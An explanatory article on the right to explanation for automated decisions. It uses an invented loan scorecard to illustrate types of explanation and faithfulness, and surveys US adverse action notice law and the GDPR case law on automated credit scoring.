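# Explaining individual algorithmic decisions: the right to explanation and whether the reasons make sense to people

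## What is an explanation of a single algorithmic decision?

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. An explanation of a single algorithmic decision is an account, meant for the person concerned, of why the process led to that result in their case. Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. But the word "explanation" covers several things, and a person refused a loan may receive one kind while wanting another.

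### One refusal, from form to letter

Suppose Ruth asks a bank for a loan to replace her car. She writes on the form how much she earns, how long she has worked for her current employer and how long she has lived at her current address. The bank also buys her record from a credit-reporting agency, a company that collects data on how people handle their debts. It uses the record to check how much of her credit card limits she has used and whether she has missed any payments recently. Ruth is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and the bank is the decision-maker. Each of the five pieces of information is a factor, which computer scientists call a feature.

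The bank puts the factors into a model, a mathematical rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction. Ruth's bank uses one of the oldest kinds, a scorecard, which assigns points to each answer and adds them up.

| Factor | Ruth's answer | Her points | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $48,000 | 35 | 45 |
| Time with present employer | 3 years | 30 | 40 |
| Time at present address | 2 years | 27 | 39 |
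| Share of credit card limits in use | 72% | 30 | 55 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None | 60 | 60 |
| Total score | | 182 | 239 |

The bank lends to applicants who score 190 or more, so Ruth misses the cut-off by eight points. A few days later she gets a letter from the bank turning her down and giving two reasons: her balances, which are too high compared with her credit limits, and her length of residence. Those are the two rows where she fell furthest short of the maximum.

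The points came from training data, which here means records of past customers whose loans have already gone well or badly. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an American bank regulator's manual whose text dates from 2007, describes the usual process. Modellers normally collect records of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 applicants whom the bank turned away. A borrower who fell 90 days behind would usually count as bad. The rejected applicants never had a loan to repay, so the modellers have to assume how they would have behaved. The modellers then narrow hundreds of candidate answers down to the few that best separate good accounts from bad.

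A typical credit-scoring model used eight to fifteen factors when the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) came out. Some lenders now work on a larger scale with machine learning, in which software finds the relationships in the data without hand-written rules. The American lender Upstart has training data covering more than 100 million repayment events, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

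The arithmetic behind a scorecard is usually a logistic regression. If p is the probability that a borrower repays, the model has the form

log (p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score

where a and b only fix the scale. In practice this means that a given number of extra points always multiplies the odds of repayment by the same amount. Say that 20 points double the odds, and that a score of 190 stands for odds of 16 to 1. An applicant exactly on the cut-off then has a 94 percent chance of repaying. Ruth, with 182, has odds of about 12 to 1, or 92 percent. The bank has refused somebody who, by its own estimate, would very probably have paid the money back.

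Real scores have the same property. The Federal Reserve quotes figures from Fair Isaac, the firm behind the widely used FICO score. About 40 percent of new accounts opened for people who scored below 520 later went bad, compared with less than 1 percent for people who scored 760 or more. Even in the lowest-scoring group, then, most accounts did not go bad. An explanation of Ruth's refusal therefore explains an uncertain prediction about people who resemble her on five counts.

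The cut-off is also a choice by the bank's management rather than a fact about Ruth. The FDIC describes it as management's way of balancing the number of loans against the losses on them, and a bank that wants to grow can lower it. If Ruth's bank had set it at 180 that month, she would have her car with the same points in every row, but the bank's letter didn't mention this.

### Outcome, logic and justification

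Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two kinds of explanation that laws require and technical methods produce. An outcome explanation, such as Ruth's letter, lists the facts about a person that led to the result and leaves out the rules. A logic explanation describes the rules, in full or in part. If the bank sent Ruth one, it might read: "We award points for five factors and lend to applicants with 190 or more. For credit card use we give 55 points to people below half of their limits, 30 to people between half and 90 percent, and 10 to people above that." It would then list the points for the other four factors.

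Selbst and Barocas acknowledge that the line between the two is not sharp. With the whole scorecard, Ruth could work out how she scored 182, so a description of the rules will often explain the outcome as well. But the reasons for one outcome do not reveal the rules. From the letter alone, she might wrongly conclude that the bank refuses everybody who uses 72 percent of their limits. A neighbour with the same answers but the full 40 points for time in a job would score 192 and get the loan, because strength in one row of a scorecard makes up for weakness in another. The Federal Reserve noted that loan officers who decide by their own judgement often set separate hurdles and may reject an application at the first one it fails. Applicants can easily mistake a short list of reasons for a list of such hurdles, even when the lender set none.

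A justification differs from both because it gives grounds for thinking that the rule is a good one. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a paper on reason-giving in law, distinguishes an explanation, which picks out the main factors behind a decision, from a justification, which adds why the decision is right and just. Ruth's bank might say: "We count card use because past customers near their limits fell behind more often than otherwise similar customers. We set the cut-off at 190 because below it we would lose more on bad loans than we earn on good ones. We checked whether any factor was acting as a stand-in for race, and removed one that was." A justification is meant to be open to dispute, and Ruth could dispute every sentence of this one, whereas in the letter she could dispute little except the figures.

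Explaining how a rule arose does not justify it. The bank's modellers would say that an answer earns 27 points because of how past accounts turned out. That may be true, but Selbst and Barocas argue that a pattern in the training data cannot by itself show that a decision was fair. They criticised the laws and techniques of 2018 for describing only how a model operates.

### Inscrutable, nonintuitive, faithful, plausible

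Ruth's scorecard is invented except for the address row, which comes from a working credit-scoring system that Winnie Taylor described in 1980, in a passage Selbst and Barocas quote. The system gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 to those who had lived there from six months to a year and five months, and 27 to those who had lived there from a year and a half to three years and five months. Applicants did not get 39 points again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. With this scoring, Ruth would have got her loan if she had moved in last month.

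She can read this rule but cannot see why it should be so. Selbst and Barocas call a rule nonintuitive when people can identify the statistical relationship behind it but can find no sensible explanation for it. They avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it suggests a result opposite to what people expect, whereas people have no basis for reasoning about a nonintuitive rule. The address row may fall between the two, since most people would expect points to rise with time. The legal scholar Paul Ohm imagined a clearer example of a nonintuitive rule, in which marketers choose which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat for breakfast.

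The dip may even have a sound statistical cause. Modellers fit the points for all the factors together, and the Federal Reserve explained that because the factors overlap, the weight on each one can differ from what it would be alone. Ruth's 27 points reflect a comparison with newcomers who match her on income, job and debts, not an assessment of everyone who has lived somewhere for two years. This could explain the numbers without giving Ruth anything she would recognise as a reason.

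A model is inscrutable when its rules are so many, complicated and entangled that a person cannot follow them from input to output. Selbst and Barocas use the modest test of whether somebody could work through the model in her head and get the right result. Ruth can do that with her scorecard and a pencil. She could not do it with a model of 1,500 factors in which the effect of her income depended on the age of her oldest account, and that effect in turn on forty other things. Inscrutability is also different from secrecy. If a bank kept a five-row scorecard in a safe, publishing it would solve the problem, but publishing the 1,500-factor model would barely help Ruth because she still could not follow it.

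The remaining two terms describe explanations, not models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which a model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. "You have lived at your address for two years, which gave you 12 points fewer than somebody who moved in last month" is faithful to Ruth's scorecard, but few people would find it convincing. Suppose a clerk writes to her instead, "You have not had credit for long enough to show us how you manage it." This is true of Ruth and sounds like something banks care about, but it is unfaithful because length of credit history is not on the scorecard.

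Software can produce the same kind of sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, supplies a reason for a model's output. Such training favours text that resembles what a person would write, but does not guarantee that it describes how the model works. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also warns that users in general can come to believe in a rationale the model never had. Misled in this way, Ruth might spend two years lengthening her credit history while her card balances stayed the same.

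She could not catch the error by reading the letter more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Readers judge whether it is plausible instead. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any account shorter than the model omits something. The bank's letter left out the ten points that Ruth lost on income and the ten she lost on time in her job, but it is still a fair summary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on AI systems that process text, calls measuring the degree of faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

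### What explanations are for

Selbst and Barocas find three purposes behind the calls for explanation. The first is respect for the person, who on this view deserves an answer whether or not she can use it, though philosophers disagree about how far the duty to give one goes. The second is to help her get a different result. The third is to give her, or someone acting for her, a basis for judging whether the decision was justified.

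Ruth's letter gives her some help in getting a different result. If she pays her cards down below half of their limits, she gains 25 points and reaches 207. The address reason doesn't help her. If she stays where she is, she will wait another five and a half years to get back to 39 points, and the quickest way to gain the missing 12 is to move house, which would bring her to 194 but presumably make her no likelier to repay. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines recourse as a change that reverses both the decision and the fact behind it, so that the bank makes the loan and the borrower repays it. Moving house would not meet that definition.

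Recourse accepts the refusal as correct, whereas contestation means arguing, from a suspicion that the decision was wrong, that it should be overturned. Freiesleben and colleagues write the lender's rule as "approve if p̂(x̃) > τ", which shows where errors can arise. Here x̃ stands for the facts the lender has on file, p̂ for the model's estimate of the chance of repayment given those facts, and τ for the threshold probability that the estimate must exceed. The file may be wrong, or the estimate may be wrong for people like Ruth even when the file is right. Even if both are right, Ruth may be one of the many people below the threshold who would have repaid.

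A letter like Ruth's helps most when the credit file contains an error. Suppose she owes $3,600 on a card with a $9,000 limit, so she is using 40 percent of the limit. The FDIC notes that some banks have not reported credit limits to the credit agencies, and that a scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance instead. If Ruth's highest balance was $5,000, the model would calculate her usage as 72 percent. A letter that included that figure would let her spot the mistake, and correcting it would be enough to get her the loan.

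The letter gives her very little help with the other errors, and none in judging whether a bank should count time at an address or set the cutoff at 190. To judge that, she would have to look at the rule and ask whether it seems reasonable. People mostly answer such questions by intuition, which doesn't help with the address row. A reason can be accurate and readable and still leave the person who receives it unable to see why it should count, so the main question about a right to reasons is which of the three purposes such a right can serve.

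## What must American lenders tell people they refuse?

The oldest working duty to explain decisions like Ruth's is in American credit law. It grew out of concern about companies amassing large quantities of information about people, which Congress addressed in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA). According to Selbst and Barocas, the Act limited who could obtain a credit report and for what purpose, let people see their own reports, and required credit-reporting agencies to have procedures for keeping the data accurate and handling disputes. It did not at first address how lenders reached their decisions.

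The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics. Amendments in 1976 added a duty to give rejected applicants reasons. Winnie Taylor wrote in 1980 that federal law had never before given applicants an automatic right to find out why they were rejected.

The details are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote. In July 2011, responsibility for the regulation moved to a new federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which then issued its own version, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

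### What the letter has to contain

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days after the application is complete. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives its reasons or tells the applicant that she has the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The duty also applies when a lender closes an existing account, makes its terms worse or declines to raise a credit limit.

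A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Ruth's bank could not tell her only that she had failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Both would be true, but she could have guessed either from the refusal.

Regulation B includes a sample form on which a lender can give its reasons by ticking any of twenty-four boxes, such as "no credit file", "length of employment", "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Other, specify". Lenders don't have to use the form, but using it properly counts as compliance, and Selbst and Barocas report that most lenders therefore tend to give reasons that appear on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises, without offering evidence, that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

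Regulation B requires lenders to give faithful reasons, whether or not anyone finds them plausible. Under the commentary, a lender's reasons must describe factors that it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the clerk who blamed Ruth's short credit history had ticked "limited credit experience" on the form, the bank would have broken the law, because Ruth's scorecard does not count that factor.

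It requires little beyond that. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant may not see how her car relates to repaying a loan. The drafters evidently foresaw that some true reasons would puzzle people, but they required lenders only to disclose those reasons, not to explain them. Ruth's letter complies on this point, although most people would take "length of residence" to mean that newcomers score worse, when on her scorecard they get full marks.

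Ruth has further rights because the bank used her credit report. The bank must name the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). These rights come from the FCRA. Congress later gave that law its own notice duty, which also covers employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report. A lender that relied on a credit score must disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries was one of them. Listing those factors does not satisfy the ECOA, because the lender may have refused for a reason that didn't affect the score. An applicant can therefore get one letter with two lists of reasons, one for the score and one for the refusal.

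### When the lender cannot follow its own model

To comply with the rule, a lender must know its own reasons. If it uses a scorecard, it can find them in the rows, but if it uses a model it cannot interpret, it may not be able to say which factors mattered most. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own method is no defence.

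Lenders can use a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method estimates the reasons for a model's output after the model has produced it. The CFPB warned in a footnote that such methods only approximate the model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models. It did not say how close the approximation had to be, which is probably the most important question for a lender with a large machine-learning model.

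In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders could not simply tick the nearest box on the sample form if it did not give the real reason. The boxes did not always fit because lenders were using data from outside the credit file and the application. If a model lowered an applicant's score because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because of future earnings. Ruth's bank has a smaller version of this problem. The closest box to her first reason is "excessive obligations in relation to income", but her scorecard compares her balances with her credit limits, not her income. The bank would have to write the real reason under "Other".

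Another of the agency's examples was a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods, or any other detail that counted. The CFPB had in mind a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces consumer law, alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited people's credit lines partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer who learned this still would not know why using her card at a night club made her a worse risk, but she would know what to object to. The CFPB argued that such detail may matter even more when a factor has no obvious link to repayment, because lenders do not have to explain the link.

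On 12 May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its 2022 circular. It has also archived its page for the 2023 circular. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency based the withdrawal on a general policy against issuing guidance and did not dispute what any of the documents said. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

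Lenders' legal duty did not change when the CFPB withdrew the circulars. The circulars were statements of policy that imposed no requirements, and their main arguments rested on the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary. These all still require specific reasons drawn from factors the lender actually scored, with no exception for complicated technology. But the withdrawal did remove a clear public warning to lenders, which a company might reasonably consider when deciding how much to spend on checking its explanations.

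### What an applicant can learn

Selbst and Barocas find three aims behind these notices: to tell people that a lender has acted against them, to teach them how they might get a different result, and to prevent discrimination. The notices achieve the first aim fairly well. Someone whose card limit has fallen learns that her lender lowered it and can find out why, though she may have to ask.

For the second aim, the Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments predicted a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". It expected applicants to gain from hearing that they were refused because, for example, they had changed jobs recently or had not lived in the area for long. It also thought they could correct any wrong information the lender had used. Taylor was less sure after looking at the reasons themselves. She thought "no credit file" and "unable to verify income" were self-explanatory,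 and an applicant can do something about both. Reasons such as "length of employment" were harder to understand or act on.

She also saw a difficulty in the word "principal". In her example, a scoring system adds up points for eight factors, and an applicant misses the cut-off by one point. A slightly better answer on any factor would have got him the loan, so all eight could be called the principal reason. Similarly, full marks in any one of the four rows where Ruth lost points would have put her over the line. Naming the two largest losses is a sensible convention, but her letter doesn't tell her that a higher income or a few more years in her job would also have been enough. The commentary allows several methods of choosing reasons, so two lenders with identical scorecards could send her different ones.

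Correcting mistakes is harder than the committee supposed, because the lender can name a factor without giving the figure it used. If a missing credit limit had inflated the figure for Ruth's card use, a letter that said only "balances too high compared with limits" would still be lawful. To find the error, she would have to suspect one, order her report from the agency named in the letter and notice the gap, which is a lot to expect. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them.

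The duty to give reasons may also have protected applicants invisibly, by discouraging lenders from building models that would be embarrassing to explain. Selbst and Barocas observed in 2018 that modern credit models seemed simpler than the system Taylor had described, and relied mostly on factors with an obvious link to default, such as past payments. They thought the two credit statutes were the likely cause, but this was an inference, and some lenders have since moved to much larger models.

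### Why one letter cannot show discrimination

The Senate committee expected that having to explain refusals would make lenders less willing to discriminate. That holds for the crudest cases, since a lender that turned people down for their race would have to lie in its letters. But a lender that used a known proxy for race could truthfully give that factor as its reason. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records could serve as proxies in unfair lending, PYMNTS reported. The sample form already has a box for "length of employment".

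Discrimination can also happen without anyone intending it. American lawyers call this disparate impact when a neutral-looking rule falls more heavily on one group, and the lender either has no legitimate business need for it or could meet that need with a less unequal rule. Suppose Ruth's bank turns down 30 of every 100 applicants from one ethnic group and 15 of every 100 from another. Most of the gap comes from the address row, because more people in the first group have lived in the same place for two or three years, which earns few points on the scorecard. Every letter the bank sends could be accurate, but no applicant could detect the gap from her own letter, because it explains only her refusal.

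Even with the whole scorecard, Ruth could only guess that the address row hurt one group more. To check, she would need to know how long people in each group had lived at their addresses. For a legal claim, she would also need to know how much the row improved the bank's predictions and whether the bank could have managed without it. The bank itself might lack some of these figures, because Regulation B sometimes bars lenders from collecting information about race and other protected characteristics. In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to collect data on applications for small-business credit, but under a rule the CFPB revised in 2026, they do not have to comply until January 2028.

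The figures would be less useful to her after 21 July 2026, when the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect. This rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which had recognised it since 1977 as the "effects test". The regulation now treats a neutral factor as discriminatory only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The agency received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

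The CFPB argued mainly that the words of the ECOA do not provide for disparate impact. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, counters that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that Congress modelled it on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate impact claims. Courts could still reject the CFPB's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule, and two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

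The rule did not change adverse action notices, so Ruth's letter would read the same. If she managed to show that the address row disadvantaged one group more than others, she would now probably have to rely on state law. She wanted a car loan, so she could not use the federal Fair Housing Act, which still allows such claims over mortgages.

### Who checks the reasons

The CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission, the banking regulators and state attorneys general can enforce parts of these laws, and applicants can sue. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the federal government had largely stepped back from enforcing the laws against discrimination in lending, and California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state do more.

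Private lawsuits are a weak check on the accuracy of refusal letters, because an applicant cannot tell from her letter whether the reasons in it are the real ones. Checking that requires comparing the letters with the model, which bank examiners are better placed to do. PYMNTS reported that in November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

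## Does the GDPR give people a right to an explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation, but only for decisions that an organisation leaves to a computer. The European Union's highest court confirmed this right only in February 2025. The GDPR governs how organisations use information about people, so it applies to phone companies, employers and insurers as well as lenders. It has no direct equivalent of the American adverse action notice. The right comes from several articles read together, and a European whose bank turns her down usually has to ask for the explanation herself.

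### What the law provides

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, which each member state had written into its own law. The directive already gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, and a right to know "the logic involved" in them. The second right could give people little information. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the credit-reporting agency SCHUFA had to tell a woman which data it had used to score her, but could keep its formula secret, including the weight of each factor.

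The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller that obtains a person's data must tell her if it makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences for her. Article 15 lets her ask for the same information later, and for a copy of her data.

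Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When a controller relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her put her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

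That list does not include an explanation. Only Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that set out its purposes. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not create rights on their own.

Suppose a bank in Vienna had used the same five-row scorecard to refuse Ruth's application, and no employee had looked at the application. She could certainly ask how the scorecard worked, but lawyers argued for a long time about whether she could also ask why she was refused.

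### The dispute over the right

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and the statistician Seth Flaxman started the debate with a paper predicting that the law would effectively create a "right to explanation". They wrote mainly for people who build machine-learning systems, and many readers assumed the right was settled.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. The only explicit mention was in a recital, and they thought lawmakers had put it there on purpose, since the European Parliament's earlier draft had included an explanation in the binding text. They also argued that the information required by Articles 13 and 14 can only describe how the system works in general, because a controller has to provide it when it obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, including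 the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", so they concluded that it had the same meaning. On this reading, Ruth could get a logic explanation but not an outcome explanation. They wanted lawmakers to add a right to explanation, and worried that people would rely on a protection they did not have.

Three pairs of scholars argued, on different grounds, that the GDPR contains the right. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person can do something with it, and that it must at least enable her to use her other rights. They also doubted that explaining a system could be separated from explaining its decisions, since the full rules often show both how the system works and why it reached a particular decision, as they do with Ruth's scorecard.

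Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé said the law guaranteed "legibility", meaning that people must be able to understand for themselves how an organisation uses their data. Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave relied mostly on the right to contest. Ruth cannot argue against a refusal without knowing the reasons for it, so a right to contest must include a right to be told them.

The timing argument works well for Articles 13 and 14 but less well for Article 15, because a person can also make an access request after the decision. The argument from the recital was harder to answer, because lawmakers had wording that granted the right and left it out of the binding text. Anyone arguing for the right had to show that the articles did not make sense without it, and Mendoza and Bygrave came closest to doing so.

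### When a credit score counts as a decision

All of this applied only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". A credit-reporting agency could say that it made no decisions, because it only sold a score to a bank, and the bank chose what to do with it. The bank could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this problem on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman after SCHUFA supplied her score. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

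The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank would not be able to. They also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they object.

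The ruling also made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each refusal. If the bank nearly always follows the agency's score, producing that score can be an automated decision even though an employee signs the refusal. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned that staff may follow a computer's recommendation because they trust it or because doing so reduces their own responsibility.

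How strongly a bank must draw on a score is still unclear. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain SCHUFA score presumably draws on it strongly enough, but one that uses the score as one of forty factors in its own model may not. In that case, the person would have to ask the lender to explain its own model.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The dispute in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK. The operator considered her not creditworthy enough, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments.

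CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK her score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her to calculate it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how the company had reached its prediction. The company had to either explain more or give proper reasons why it could not. The decision became final, and CK asked the City of Vienna, the authority responsible, to enforce it. The city refused, saying Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing since the judgment, so she went to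 court again.

The Vienna Administrative Court then saw clear signs of a more serious problem, that the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK was false. That information, including the score, showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the assessment actually used had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The score explained to CK was apparently not the one that had lost her the contract.

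Because it had to say exactly what the company must hand over, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different answers earned the same value

For Ruth, this would amount to the whole scorecard, including the bands in the address row.

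The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the company's account of its rule was true. The Vienna court thought that without such a check, the right to information would be worthless, since a controller could send people anything it liked. But the list would contain other people's data, and the formula might be a trade secret. In February 2022 the court put a long series of questions about these issues to the Court of Justice.

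### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and what result it reached. Ruth can therefore ask for an outcome explanation as well as a logic explanation if Article 22 covers the decision.

The Court began with the wording in the EU's languages, all of which are equally valid. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian version refers to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish versions put more emphasis on the information's importance. The English "meaningful" can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The Court combined these senses. It did much the same with "logic", where the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version uses a word for principles.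 A controller must now explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in reaching a result.

The judges then said that the main purpose of this information is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly unless they first understand the reasons for it. This is very close to Mendoza and Bygrave's argument, and it also fits Selbst and Powles's view that information should be judged by what it enables people to do. Wachter and her colleagues were right that Recital 71 did not create a right, but the Court used it to support its interpretation of Article 15.

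A controller cannot meet the duty by sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court's position matches guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, under which controllers should find simple ways to explain the rationale or criteria behind a decision. But a controller also cannot refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complicated. The explanation must at least let the person understand which of her data the controller used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the controller used them.

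The judges suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is roughly what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Ruth's bank could write to her: "You scored 182 and needed 190. If you had been using less than half of your card limits, you would have scored 207. If you had moved into your home last month, you would have scored 194." This would tell Ruth more than the two reasons in her American letter, because it shows how much each factor mattered and that either change would have been enough.

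It would also leave her as puzzled as before about the address. The Court required an explanation that people can understand, and Ruth would understand that moving house would have got her the loan. But the Court did not require the bank to explain why time at an address should count. She could raise that when she contests the decision, though she would have to guess why the bank has the rule.

The Court said less about how CK could tell whether the explanation was true. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, and the Court said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it had arrived at the assessment that counted against CK and, if the Vienna court confirmed that the company had shown her a different one, explain the difference. But the judges did not say that people must receive enough information to check the explanation. They pointed out only that CK could use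 her right of access to check whether her data were correct. She might confirm that the company had her age and address right without learning whether it had weighted them equally.

They also did not say whether a controller may rely on a post hoc explanation that only approximates its model. The CFPB left the same question open for American lenders. An estimate of what a model did arguably does not describe the procedure "actually applied". If courts took that view strictly, some of the most complex models could become very hard to use lawfully for these decisions.

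### Trade secrets

Austrian law at the time generally denied people a right of access if it would put a business or trade secret at risk. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule that decides such cases in the company's favour in advance. A recital of the GDPR protects trade secrets, but it adds that this protection should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

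A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must now give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, which could well include a scoring formula.

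This gives the authorities a way to catch an unfaithful explanation. With the formula and the list of other people's scores, the Vienna judges could test whether Dun & Bradstreet had described its method correctly, even if CK never saw either. But CK had to go to court first. A company can still answer an ordinary request by claiming a trade secret, and most people refused a €10 phone contract will not take the matter further.

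### What people receive when they ask

CK's case suggests how hard the right can be to use. She won a final judgment in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still waiting to learn how the company had assessed her. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling did not end the dispute, because the court only interprets EU law and sends the case back to the national court.

In a 2022 paper, Bart Custers and Anne-Sophie Heijne compared what Article 15 seems to require with how organisations answered real access requests, and found that the answers generally fell short. The Court had not yet said what Article 15 meant, so some of the organisations may have read it more narrowly in good faith.

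Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had more success by going to court in Amsterdam. In March 2021 the district court found that Ola's system for deducting money from drivers' earnings made automated decisions, and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria. It ruled for Uber over accounts closed for suspected fraud, because Uber said that its employees reviewed such cases. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed. It was not persuaded that the employees had done much more than accept the software's decisions, so it treated the closures as automated and ordered Uber to explain them. It also rejected Uber's argument that this would reveal too much about how it detected fraud. Later that year the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained the decisions to two of the drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

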